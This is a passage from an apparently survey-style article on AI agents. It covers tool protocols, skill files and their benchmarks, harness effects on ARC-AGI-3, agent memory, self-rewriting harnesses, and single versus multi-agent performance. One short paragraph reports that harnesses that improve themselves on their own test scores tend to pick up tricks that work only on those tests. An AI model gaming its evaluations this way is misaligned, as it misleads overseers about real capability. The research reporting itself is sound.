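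The model doesn't have to handle everything a tool uses, either. The Model Context Protocol project's November 2026 draft rules for files include a tool that saves a PDF to a folder. The client attaches the PDF, so the model doesn't need to read or copy its contents.

MCP has spread quickly. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), published the same day, gives more than 400 million, four times the figure at the start of the year. By mid-November, *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* counted about 656 million downloads in 30 days for the Python and TypeScript kits alone, and 64,935 servers in the official registry. According to the project's blog, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, to keep it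 independent of any one company.

These figures show that developers have adopted the protocol, but they don't measure how much it helps. Automated systems may download the same kit many times, and a server in the registry may have no users. A better sign of real use is a statement by the company Honeycomb, quoted in the July release post, that agents make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive queries.

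According to the Model Context Protocol project's August 2026 roadmap, a server with 100 tools fills part of the model's context with descriptions before the user has asked anything, and models tend to choose tools less well as the list grows. The maintainers plan to let servers show a few tools first and reveal more as the conversation narrows. Until something like that works well, the number of available tools can grow much faster than the number one model can use.

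### How an agent finds and loads a skill file

A skill file explains how to do a job, but the agent still needs tools to do it. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the main harnesses load these files in stages. When a session starts, the harness looks through its skill folders and adds only each skill's name and short description to the model's context. If the model selects a skill, the harness loads the full instructions. The agent opens any scripts or reference documents only as it needs them. An agent can therefore have many skills installed without reading them all, though even the short descriptions take up space in the context.

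Most skills are small. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *SkillsBench* that 60% of a sample of about 767,000 skills consisted of a single file, and that the main instructions had a median length of about 1,200 tokens. They counted about two million skills in all, compared with 37,000 in January 2026, although the total includes duplicates across sources. The average skill scored only 6.2 out of 12 on their quality scale.

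### What curated skill files add

To test whether skill files help, Li and colleagues gave agents the same tasks with and without them. The 87 tasks covered eight domains, and most would take a human specialist one to four hours. Each task had fixed data and an automatic test of the result. People chose suitable skill files for every task, but the instructions never mentioned them, so the agent had to notice and open them itself. The files could explain how to solve a class of problems but could not contain the answer to the task.

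The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with three trials per task in each condition, for a total of 9,396 runs. Curated skill files raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%, a gain of 16.6 percentage points. All 18 combinations improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points.

Combinations that start with a high pass rate have less room to improve, so Li and colleagues also calculated

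normalised gain = (pass rate with skill files − pass rate without) ÷ (100% − pass rate without)

For example, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex harness rose from 46.8% to 66.5%. It gained 19.7 of a possible 53.2 points, so its normalised gain was 37%. The average over all 18 combinations was 25.5%. The table shows eight of them.

| Model | Harness | Without skill files | With skill files | Gain (points) | Normalised gain |
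|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenHands | 51.5% | 67.3% | 15.8 | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 46.8% | 66.5% | 19.7 | 37.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 43.0% | 61.2% | 18.2 | 31.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | OpenHands | 42.1% | 53.1% | 11.1 | 19.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 60.8% | 24.8 | 38.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenHands | 33.8% | 52.8% | 19.0 | 28.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | OpenHands | 32.7% | 58.4% | 25.7 | 38.1% |
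| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | OpenHands | 16.0% | 20.1% | 4.1 | 4.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite had the most room to improve and gained the least, perhaps because a model has to be fairly capable to follow a specialist's procedure. But capability can't be the whole explanation, since Claude Opus 4.8, one of the strongest models without skill files, gained only 8.4 points. Skill files can partly make up for a weaker model. MiniMax M2.7 passed 34.9% of the time with them, slightly more than GLM 5.1 did without them.

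The gains also varied by domain.

| Domain | Gain (points) | Without skill files | With skill files | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural science | 28.8 | 42.0% | 70.8% | 14 |
| Media and content production | 24.1 | 23.3% | 47.4% | 5 |
| Cybersecurity | 18.9 | 29.5% | 48.4% | 7 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 15.7 | 23.9% | 39.6% | 14 |
| Finance and economics | 14.2 | 19.1% | 33.3% | 9 |
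| Office work | 12.6 | 40.5% | 53.0% | 14 |
| Software engineering | 11.6 | 37.6% | 49.2% | 16 |
| Mathematics and operations research | 9.7 | 45.7% | 55.4% | 8 |

Mathematics gained less than natural science even though the two started at similar levels, so the gap isn't simply due to mathematics having less room to improve. Li and colleagues think skill files help most with specialised procedures that are rare in pretraining data, which already includes a great deal of mathematics and code.

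One task was to use river flow records to identify places at risk of flooding. Without skill files, agents improvised the statistics and passed in 1.9% of runs. With a skill file that named the distribution the US Geological Survey normally uses and gave the exact function calls, they passed in 68.5%. The models may well have seen this distribution in pretraining. If so, the file helped mainly by identifying which of the methods they had already learned was right for the task.

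On 13 of the 87 tasks, agents did worse with skill files. Li and colleagues found that some files recommended an unnecessarily heavy procedure, replaced a better approach the model would have chosen itself, or led the agent to software it couldn't debug. The evidence of harm is weak, though, because each task had 54 runs per condition, so even the largest drop, 7.4 percentage points, was a difference of only four runs.

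#### More files, smaller gains

The benchmark also gives some evidence that the gains do not keep accumulating as skills are added. Tasks with one skill gained 18.0 points, those with two or three gained 19.0, and those with four or more gained 10.1. Gains also varied with the length of the instructions, from 19.0 points for short ones and 21.5 for medium-length ones to 0.7 for the longest, although only five tasks had instructions that long.

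Li and colleagues suggest that extra material creates overhead or conflicting guidance. But they compared different tasks. Skill files may have been less able to help with the tasks that had four or more skills, even though agents without any files passed those tasks about as often as the others. They didn't add skill files one at a time to the same task, which would have been a better test.

#### How the choice of tasks affects the average

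Reviewers accepted only 87 of 400 proposed tasks. They required tasks to be significantly easier with skill files and rejected those that showed no measurable difference. The average gain of 16.6 points therefore applies to tasks that reviewers chose partly because skill files helped.

If, for every task they accepted, the reviewers had rejected another on which skill files made no difference, the average gain across both groups would be 8.3 points, half the reported figure. The skill files were also unusually good, averaging 10.1 for quality, compared with 6.2 for skills in general. Li and colleagues call this an optimistic scenario.

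The experiment also does not show which part of a skill file helps. The agents with skill files had more text to read, and no comparison group received irrelevant text of the same length. But extra text alone seems unlikely to have caused the largest gains, such as the one on flood risk, where the file supplied a particular method.

### Skill files that agents write for themselves

If models already know many of these procedures, they might be able to write their own skill files. Li and colleagues tested this on three combinations. An agent saw the task and wrote skill files without solving it. Then, in a separate session, an agent with a fresh context tried to solve the task with those files.

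| Harness and model | No skill files | Written by the agent | Curated by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower with their own files than with no files. Claude Code scored lower even though its model ran at a higher effort setting than in the baseline.

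Li and colleagues examined a small number of runs to find out why. In 10 of 12 runs with Codex and Gemini CLI, the solving agent never opened or mentioned the files. In Claude Code, the session that wrote the files and the session that solved the task shared one trial, so writing the files could use up the time for solving the task. On one task, the first session produced a correct 3D model but saved it only as a temporary file, because it had been instructed not to solve the task. The trial ended before the second session produced anything.

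Some files also presented mistakes as fact. One listed a 3D scan's units as millimetres, and the agent followed the file's unit conversion and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, which weakens this example.

These explanations don't fully account for the losses. An unopened file should leave an agent at its baseline, not 11 points below it. In Codex and Gemini CLI, the agents had written the files in advance, so writing them took no time away from solving. Mistakes in the files that agents did open may explain some of the drop, but Li and colleagues chose runs with extreme differences, so those runs can't show how common each problem was.

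A skill file that a model writes before attempting a task contains only information the model already had or could get by inspecting the task. Curated files add outside knowledge. An agent that builds a library from experience has more to record because it has observed which attempts worked.

### Choosing from a full library

In *SkillsBench*, people had already selected the right files, and agents usually opened them. In ordinary use, an agent has to pick a relevant skill from those on the computer. Dong and colleagues designed *SkillBuffBench* to measure how much having to choose lowers performance. Each agent attempts the same task with no skill files, with files a person has selected, and with an installed library it must choose from.

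Suppose an agent scores 40% with no skill files, 60% with files selected for it, and 50% when it has to choose from the library itself. Having to choose then halves its gain, from 20 points to 10. The researchers also record which skills the agent loads, so they can tell whether it failed to find the right one or found it and still failed the task.

Each condition also runs with memory on and off. Notes from an earlier attempt can contain the same procedure as a skill file, and a second trial that can read them isn't independent of the first. All 11 models run in all four harnesses, which separates the effect of the model from that of the harness. With three repeats of each task, the design requires 3,168 runs.

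The November 2026 version of *SkillBuffBench* describes this design but has no results yet. It has only four tasks, two from materials science and two from biology, so its first results won't support a precise average. In one task, the agent identifies a crystal structure from an X-ray pattern, and it scores zero if it names the wrong structure, however well its calculated pattern fits the data. The experts who contributed the tasks also supplied the skill files they use in their own work. One of the four harnesses, Ginkley, comes from BraneMatrix, the corresponding author's company, so an outside replication would be useful.

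### How much depends on the harness

The harness can change how much a skill file helps. Opus 4.7 started at nearly the same level in Claude Code and OpenHands, but the same skill files added 18.2 points in Claude Code and 11.1 in OpenHands. Gemini 3.1 Pro also gained more in Google's own harness. But GPT-5.5 had slightly higher pass rates in OpenHands than in Codex, so a company's own harness isn't always better. Li and colleagues found that some harnesses reliably get the model to use a skill file, while in others the model acknowledges the file's contents but doesn't use them.

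The harness had an even larger effect on ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar environments. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores for the same model. The model scored 62.7% at a cost of $26,000 in ARC Prize's standard harness, where it carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% at a cost of $19,000 in a harness that uses OpenAI's own context management, which keeps the model's reasoning available across requests and condenses long conversations.

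The extra 37.2 points seem to come from letting the model reuse its own earlier work, which also made the run cheaper. They aren't evidence that another system passed it knowledge. The model had the same weights in both runs, and ARC Prize published both scores on the day it launched, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. OpenAI explains in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* that it trains and deploys its models with their reasoning retained and long conversations summarised, whereas the official harness cut off old context. ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without any provider's special settings makes the comparison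 fair. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but the higher score with OpenAI's settings is closer to what a customer would get.

#### The same model with and without tools

The closest thing to a test of tools on ARC-AGI-3 comes from the developers of Strands Agents, an open-source harness. *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with basic tools for running commands, searching text and handling files, compared with its official score of 30.16%.

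The difference of nearly 70 points can't all be credited to the tools. The Strands harness also changed how the model managed its context, and context management alone made a large difference for GPT-6 Astra. The two scores may also come from different sets of environments, and Strands Agents was testing its own product.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports scores for an older model, Opus 4.6, with and without an added harness that people had designed with a few public environments in mind. In a variant of one environment, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. In another environment, it scored 0% both ways. We would expect this pattern if the harness gave the model a new but narrow ability.

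### Does a tool add generality or one more ability?

A calculator would give a model one new ability, multiplying large whole numbers reliably. Many jobs involve arithmetic, so the benefit could be wide. But the model would still have to decide what to calculate. On the flood-risk task, the agents could already run statistical software, but they needed the right method.

Search covers much more, because one tool gives access to published information on almost any subject. A system with search should do well on more kinds of question, which makes it more general if generality means breadth. But search helps only if someone has written down something useful and the model finds it and applies it correctly. In Feng and colleagues' survey of physicians, general models with web search still scored below OpenEvidence. Unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 environments are designed so that a system has nothing to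 look up.

Code execution seems most likely to add generality, because it lets a model make new tools. In the segmentation study by Cao and colleagues, the agents had no ready-made program for outlining each organ or tumour, so they wrote one. A computer can in principle carry out any procedure that somebody can specify exactly, so a model that can program could handle tasks that the makers of its tools never considered.

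The model still has to work out the procedure. The same interpreter would do little for a model that can't program, and it doesn't provide even a good model with the rules of a new environment. Any generality comes from the model and the interpreter together. Connecting more tools doesn't necessarily increase it, and a model that programs well may gain little from a tool it could have written itself.

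Some tools contain knowledge that a programmer can't easily recreate. Without a large set of tissue slides to learn from, a coding agent couldn't write a program that describes such slides the way MedGemma 1.5 does. Calling MedGemma as a tool would give the agent that ability immediately, but only for the kinds of images MedGemma was trained to interpret.

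## Do agents that store what they learn keep improving?

In SkillsBench, agents did worse with skill files they had written before attempting a task, but an agent can also take notes on tasks it has finished. If those notes help with later tasks, the agent could accumulate abilities without any change to the model.

Most agents of this kind repeat the same cycle:

1. The agent attempts a task while the harness records its actions and their results.
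2. A model, often the agent's own, turns the record into a short lesson or a procedure, written as text or code.
3. The harness stores the lesson or procedure in a library.
4. When a new task arrives, the harness looks for stored entries that resemble it and adds them to the model's context.

Voyager, a 2023 agent that played Minecraft, is an early example. It built a library of programs as it explored, and its developers tested the library in a new Minecraft world, according to *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026). Voyager saved one program for each task it completed and never combined programs that did nearly the same thing.

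### Can one model use what another has learned?

In *SKILL-DISCO*, Guo, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a library that does combine them. They started with GPT-4o's successful attempts at household tasks in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent might have to find a mug, clean it and put it on a desk. Their method cut each attempt into pieces, such as searching for an object, and grouped the pieces that followed the same pattern. It turned each group into a Python function and kept only the functions that worked on further tasks.

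The library contained five functions, and six models used it unchanged on 134 new tasks. A separate library of 20 functions, also made with GPT-4o, covered WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites. The table gives success rates.

| Model | ALFWorld, no library | ALFWorld, with library | WebArena, no library | WebArena, with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.2% | 91.0% | 10.1% | 18.7% |
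| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.5% | 98.5% | 21.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.6% | 94.8% | 18.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o | 96.3% | 99.3% | 23.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.8% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 33.7% |
| GPT-5-chat | 91.0% | 98.5% | 32.5% | 37.0% |

With the library, Qwen3.5-9B did better on ALFWorld than GPT-4o without it, but by only three tasks out of 134. GPT-4o, which made the library, scored 99.3% when using it, so the small model roughly caught up with GPT-4o but didn't overtake it. ALFWorld also suits this method unusually well because it has few kinds of action and their results are predictable, so one search routine works in almost any room. The gains on websites were mostly much smaller.

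*SKILLGEN* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested transfer between more pairs of models. Its system compares an agent's successes with its failures and writes one skill for each kind of task. It then runs the agent on the same tasks with and without the skill, and subtracts the number of successes the skill broke from the number of failures it fixed. If the difference is too small, the system rejects the skill.

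Six models each wrote one skill per benchmark for four benchmarks, and the other five models used each skill, which gives 120 transfers. The borrowed skill lowered the receiving model's score in 30% of transfers and raised it by more than 5 percentage points in 42%. The 30% is somewhat low because Ma and colleagues replaced rejected skills with empty ones, which should leave a score unchanged. The best source of skills wasn't always the strongest model. On ALFWorld, it was the small Qwen-2.5-7B.

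Stored experience seems to add less when an agent is already good at a task. *Evolver* (2026) tested 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Stored procedures improved nine of them and left seven unchanged, raising the overall success rate from 83.1% to 87.5%. *SEAR* (2026), a study of robot agents, found that libraries helped mid-level models most, because weak models wrote little worth saving and strong ones had little left to gain. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that weak models could use a stronger model's library instead.

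### Why smaller procedures may transfer better

Suppose an agent has emailed the March sales report to Ana and now has to invite Ben to a meeting. A record of the whole first task is of limited use, and following it could lead the agent to attach a report. But both tasks involve looking up an email address, so a procedure for that step alone could help with either.

*Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with 11 models on tasks involving everyday apps, office documents and data science. One agent saved a skill after each task, while another divided each task into subtasks and saved a skill after each subtask. The skills were either written notes or Python functions. The table gives average success rates.

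| Agent | No skills | Skills as text | Skills as code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves whole tasks | 22.1% | 20.9% | 18.0% |
| Saves subtasks | 24.8% | 26.7% | 25.3% |

On average, whole-task skills made the agents worse and subtask skills made them slightly better, though the gains are small relative to the uncertainty in these averages. Some individual effects were large. On the everyday-app tasks, whole-task code lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate from 68.1% to 52.3%, while subtask code raised it from 68.3% to 77.5%. Text was therefore not the better format for every model. Guo and colleagues also got good results with code, perhaps because they tested each function before keeping it.

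The researchers then looked for a way to predict which skills would be useful. They measured how similar each skill was to every task description, using embeddings, and defined

utility = specificity × abstractness

- Specificity is the chance that the skill is at least as similar to its closest task as two randomly chosen tasks are to each other.
- Abstractness is the share of tasks to which the skill is relevant. The researchers turn its similarities to the tasks into proportions that add up to 1, calculate from their entropy how many tasks the skill effectively covers, and divide by the total number of tasks.

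In a made-up example with four tasks, there are six pairs of tasks to compare with.

| Skill | Similarity to each task | Specificity | Abstractness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email the March sales report to Ana | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 6 of 6 pairs = 1 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Look up a contact's email address | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 5 of 6 pairs = 0.83 | 1 | 0.83 |
| Check your work | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1 of 6 pairs = 0.17 | 1 | 0.17 |

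The sales-report skill closely matches only one task, and the advice to check your work applies to every task but only weakly, so both score low. Looking up an address closely matches many tasks, so it scores higher.

Agents succeeded more often on tasks for which they had retrieved high-utility skills. For the agent that saved subtasks, the success rate rose from 22.8% in the group of tasks with the lowest skill utility to 31.0% in the group with the highest. Because this could happen if easier tasks were also closer to the skills in the library, Feng and colleagues split each library at its median utility and reran the agent on the same tasks with one half at a time. The agent succeeded more often with the high-utility half, for both whole-task and subtask skills. Calculating the utility score requires no trial runs, but it requires descriptions of the tasks, so a developer would have to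 know roughly what the agent will face.

### What happens as experience builds up

These experiments show that reuse can save work. Other researchers have tracked the gains as an agent's experience grows and found that they can rise, flatten or fall.

The clearest rise is in *XferAgent* (2026), where agents on two different harnesses shared their experience. Average accuracy on GAIA, a set of questions that require research and tools, was 40.4% with two agents, 47.2% with four and 55.0% with eight. Each agent had practised on 20 questions, so accuracy rose 7 to 8 points with each doubling of experience. But the number of agents and the amount of experience rose together, so the study doesn't show which of them mattered.

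In *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026), agents completed between zero and six basic tasks in a simulated environment before attempting harder ones. Completing one basic task raised the success rate on the harder tasks from 8–10% to 28–40%, but completing more did not keep raising it.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, followed agents for longer and found that performance eventually fell. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, an agent succeeded in 20% of tests without memory, 64% with lessons from 8 examples, and 20% again with lessons from 128. Newer models had the same trouble when a coding agent was free to inspect, revise and delete its own notes on a series of visual puzzles:

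| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 ended above its starting point.

In one test, Zhang and colleagues took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory and had it write lessons from the correct solutions, one puzzle at a time. After ten rounds, it could solve only about half of them. The starting score of 100% may exaggerate the fall, because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved. They then repeated the experiment ten times on 33 puzzles that the model could solve at least sometimes. The fall was smaller, but much harder to attribute to chance. The average success rate was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round and 38.5% after ten.

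#### Larger libraries are harder to search

A larger skill library can make it harder for an agent to pick the right skill. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) tested how well GPT models did this with libraries of different sizes. According to the survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026), the models were right 96–98% of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78% with 128 and 64% with 256. The skills were artificial and the models didn't have to carry out the tasks, so real agents could run into trouble at a quite different library size.

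*Skill-Use* (2026) found that performance dropped between one skill and ten, then changed little up to 30. Most failures came from agents not using any skill, rather than choosing the wrong one.

Better search can delay the problem. *Graph-of-Skills* (2026) records which skills depend on others and retrieves them together. Its advantage over simpler methods was largest at 1,000 skills and still substantial at 2,000. *CaSKG* (2026) used a similar approach with up to 2,000 skills, and found that one model did best with 500 and another with 1,000.

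Duplicates in a library may matter more than its size. When Guo and colleagues skipped the grouping step and made functions from each successful attempt separately, they got 43 overlapping functions instead of five. GPT-4o's success rate on ALFWorld fell to 53.0%, below the 96.3% it reached with no library.

### Why more memory can make an agent worse

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi et al., 2026) examined 355 cases in which an agent using memory failed a task that it had solved in all three attempts without memory. An AI model compared the runs and traced 52% of the failures to a stored lesson that the agent had followed. The lesson was wrong in 70 cases and didn't apply to the task in 41. In 45 cases the agent misused a sound lesson, and in 28 it overlooked a better one. The other failures had no visible link to memory. When agents without memory reran tasks they usually solved,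 they still failed 9.7% of them, so some of these other failures were probably due to chance.

Agents easily draw false lessons because they often learn only whether a whole attempt succeeded. An agent that took 30 actions has to guess which ones mattered. In one ALFWorld task, an agent followed a rule that the task would end once the object was beside a lit lamp. The record of the attempt that produced this rule contradicted it, but the agent had only the rule. Lee and colleagues linked every lesson to the full record of the attempt it came from so that the agent could check it. Average scores rose from 79.5 without memory to 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with the links.

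Other lessons are true when the agent writes them but become false later. In one game in ARC-AGI-3, a control that moves two markers together on one level moves them apart on the next. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 kept using the old direction on the new level in all three of its runs. In two runs, it then made the direction a setting in its program, and it adapted within a few actions when the control reversed again. In the other run, it only corrected the value and made the same mistake on the following level.

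In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well 20 models keep their notes up to date. They built 18 simulated environments and changed some of the rules partway through without telling the agents. For example, a folder might move while the rules for using its contents stayed the same. The tasks were built to share information, and rediscovering it used up a limited budget. Keeping notes helped a great deal overall, raising Kimi-K3's average score from 22 to 74. But after the first task affected by a change, no model had correctly recorded more than 38% of what was new.

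A lesson can also be too specific to one task. When Zhang and colleagues gave an agent many puzzles of one kind, its notes kept helping with exact repeats but failed on simple variations.

#### The damage done by rewriting

Many systems merge new lessons into old ones to keep the memory short. Zhang and colleagues found that this step did much of the damage. They gave GPT-5.4 the same experience in the same order and changed only how it updated its memory:

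| How the agent updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Adds and deletes lessons but never edits them | 64.0% |
| Adds lessons without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Each rewrite loses some detail, and later rewrites build on earlier mistakes. But an agent can't keep every record, because it would eventually have too much to read. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also cites evidence that full records can harm transfer to a different task in cases where more abstract lessons don't. Keeping short lessons with links to the records, as Lee and colleagues did, looks like a reasonable compromise.

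Testing each revision and keeping the best one helps too. When Ma and colleagues let their system revise a skill over eight rounds, the last version lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while the best version raised it by 8.1. Both figures come from the tasks used to choose the best version, so the 8.1 is probably too high.

### Agents that rewrite their own harness

An agent that can program can edit its own code as well as its notes. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that does this, though its underlying language model stays the same. It keeps an archive of earlier versions and repeatedly picks one to modify, so it can continue from another version when a change doesn't lead to improvement.

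Several successors have changed how the search works. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) compares the attempts of several versions before editing, so that a useful change in one line of descent can spread to another. Hyperagents, described in the book *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), can also edit the procedure that produces the edits, so in principle they could get better at improving themselves. Live-SWE-agent works on a smaller scale. It starts with only a command line and writes new tools while solving a task, according to *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026).

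Some of these improvements carry over to new tasks and models. *Mendel Gödel Machine* reports better results than earlier methods on unfamiliar benchmarks and with other models. In *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), a system improved a harness on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks. Without further changes, the harness also worked on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, and with models from three other families. But the researchers had set its time and step limits to suit GPT-5.4, which makes the comparison between models hard to interpret. Both benchmarks also involve working with software, so the harness may have improved only at software work.

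Improving is harder when tasks are more varied. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks of 50 tasks that changed in subject, in the procedure required or in the whole environment, and compared three ways of learning from the tasks. Averaged over four task sequences, retrieving stored lessons had added 2.5 percentage points by the end, rewriting part of the prompt had added 3.7, and rewriting the whole harness had added 1.4.

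One sequence shows why the gains were so small. In the first block of tasks, users left out necessary information, so the agent had to ask for it. In the second, users supplied everything, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. Rewriting the prompt raised accuracy on the first kind of task by 15.5 points, but only 2.5 points of that gain remained after the second block. Retrieving lessons didn't prevent the problem, because the two kinds of request looked alike, so the agent retrieved lessons meant for the other kind.

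A harness that uses its own test scores to improve itself can also pick up tricks that work only on those tests. The survey *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) concludes that unrestricted rewrites tend to introduce such tricks and to break connections between parts of the program.

### Should experience go into text or weights?

Developers could instead train the model on its experience. This takes up no room in the context, but training on new tasks can erase abilities the model already had. This severe form of negative transfer is called catastrophic forgetting. Chen and colleagues note that fine-tuning on a few recent interactions is known to weaken general abilities, and that retraining a large model after every session would be far too expensive. Mixing in older data reduces the loss, and Google's team did this with general instructions when it trained TranslateGemma.

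*Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared the two approaches in embodied agents, which act in a physical or simulated environment. The agent that retrieved its experience as text had a success rate 23 percentage points higher than one trained on its experience through distillation. The researchers had committed to this comparison in advance, which makes the result more credible, but the two agents also differed in their other training. In an unplanned comparison, adding retrieval to an agent with unchanged weights raised its success rate by 34 percentage points.

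Agents that store what they learn as text can also forget, as happened with the rewritten prompts, but the damage is easier to find and undo in text than in a model's weights. Zhang and colleagues traced some failures on WebShop to a single stored procedure that kept the agent clicking "Next" instead of "Buy Now". Deleting that procedure raised the success rate.

However, some abilities can't be stored as notes. An agent that stores only text can learn when to call MedGemma and how to use its answers, but it would still need MedGemma to read a tissue slide.

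## Can a group of AI agents do what none of its members can?

An agent that can't read a tissue slide could ask one that can, so a group of agents might complete a task that no member could complete alone. But something can go wrong with every message between agents, so a group has to gain more from its members' abilities than it loses in passing work between them.

### Errors in a chain and errors in choosing

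Suppose a task has ten steps, all of which must be right, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If errors are independent, the chance of finishing without one is

0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

The same calculation applies to a single agent that takes all ten steps. A group does worse when dividing the work adds steps. With two handovers that also each succeed 95% of the time, the chance of success falls to 0.95^12, or 54%.

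Checking can recover most of the loss. Suppose a checker catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a correct one, and sends each wrong step back for another attempt with the usual 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + (0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.988

and all ten succeed 89% of the time. But an agent that got a step wrong once may well get it wrong again. If the second attempt works only half the time, the chance of finishing drops to 74%.

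A group of specialists also needs a way to choose between them. Suppose three specialists each answer 90% of questions correctly in their own field and 30% outside it, and a router sends 80% of questions to the right one. The group scores

(0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.30) = 0.78

A generalist that is right 80% of the time in every field would do better, even though each specialist beats it by ten points in its own field. If the router is right with probability r, the group scores 0.3 + 0.6r, which beats the generalist only when r is above 0.83. Repair would help here too, raising the group's score to 84% if the specialists recognised half of the misdirected questions and passed them to the right specialist.

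### One agent or several on the same budget

Groups usually make more model calls than single agents, and extra calls can help even without cooperation. A fair comparison therefore has to give both the same resources. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to do this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of group: agents that worked separately, agents that reported to an orchestrator, agents that debated with one another, and agents that both reported to an orchestrator and debated. The table gives average success rates.

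| Task | Single agent | Best kind of group | Worst kind of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

The best groups raised the success rate in finance by 81% in relative terms, but every kind of group lowered it in Minecraft, by 39% to 70%. The average relative change across all six benchmarks was −0.3%.

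Financial analysis is easy to split among agents. One agent can read the news about a merger while another searches company filings and a third assesses the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent can craft a stone wall in three moves, by looking up the recipe, putting the stone in place and crafting. The group gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third, although only the crafting was needed.

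Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This threshold is a rough guide at best. Compared with a single agent, debating agents did better on office tasks, where the single agent scored 62.9%, and groups with an orchestrator did worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent scored 34.4%. The software and command-line results also come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and group.

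It's unclear how closely the experiment matched the computation used by groups and single agents. Kim and colleagues say they gave both the same total allowance of steps and reasoning tokens, but they also report that groups used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens. If the groups did use more, some of the gain in finance may come from the extra computation, and a tight budget can't explain the losses in Minecraft.

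In the study, agents that worked separately "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work that coordination failures caused, not the number of wrong results. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

Each added agent also helped less as groups grew. In tests with up to nine agents, groups of Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven and worse with more. The number of turns grew faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues' fitted curve predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, compared with 7.2 for one, but this prediction is uncertain because the curve is based on a few averages from much smaller groups.

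#### Equal thinking

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled computation more directly. They fixed the number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning towards an answer, and used questions that require linking several facts. A single agent got the whole budget, while the agents in each of five kinds of group divided it among themselves.

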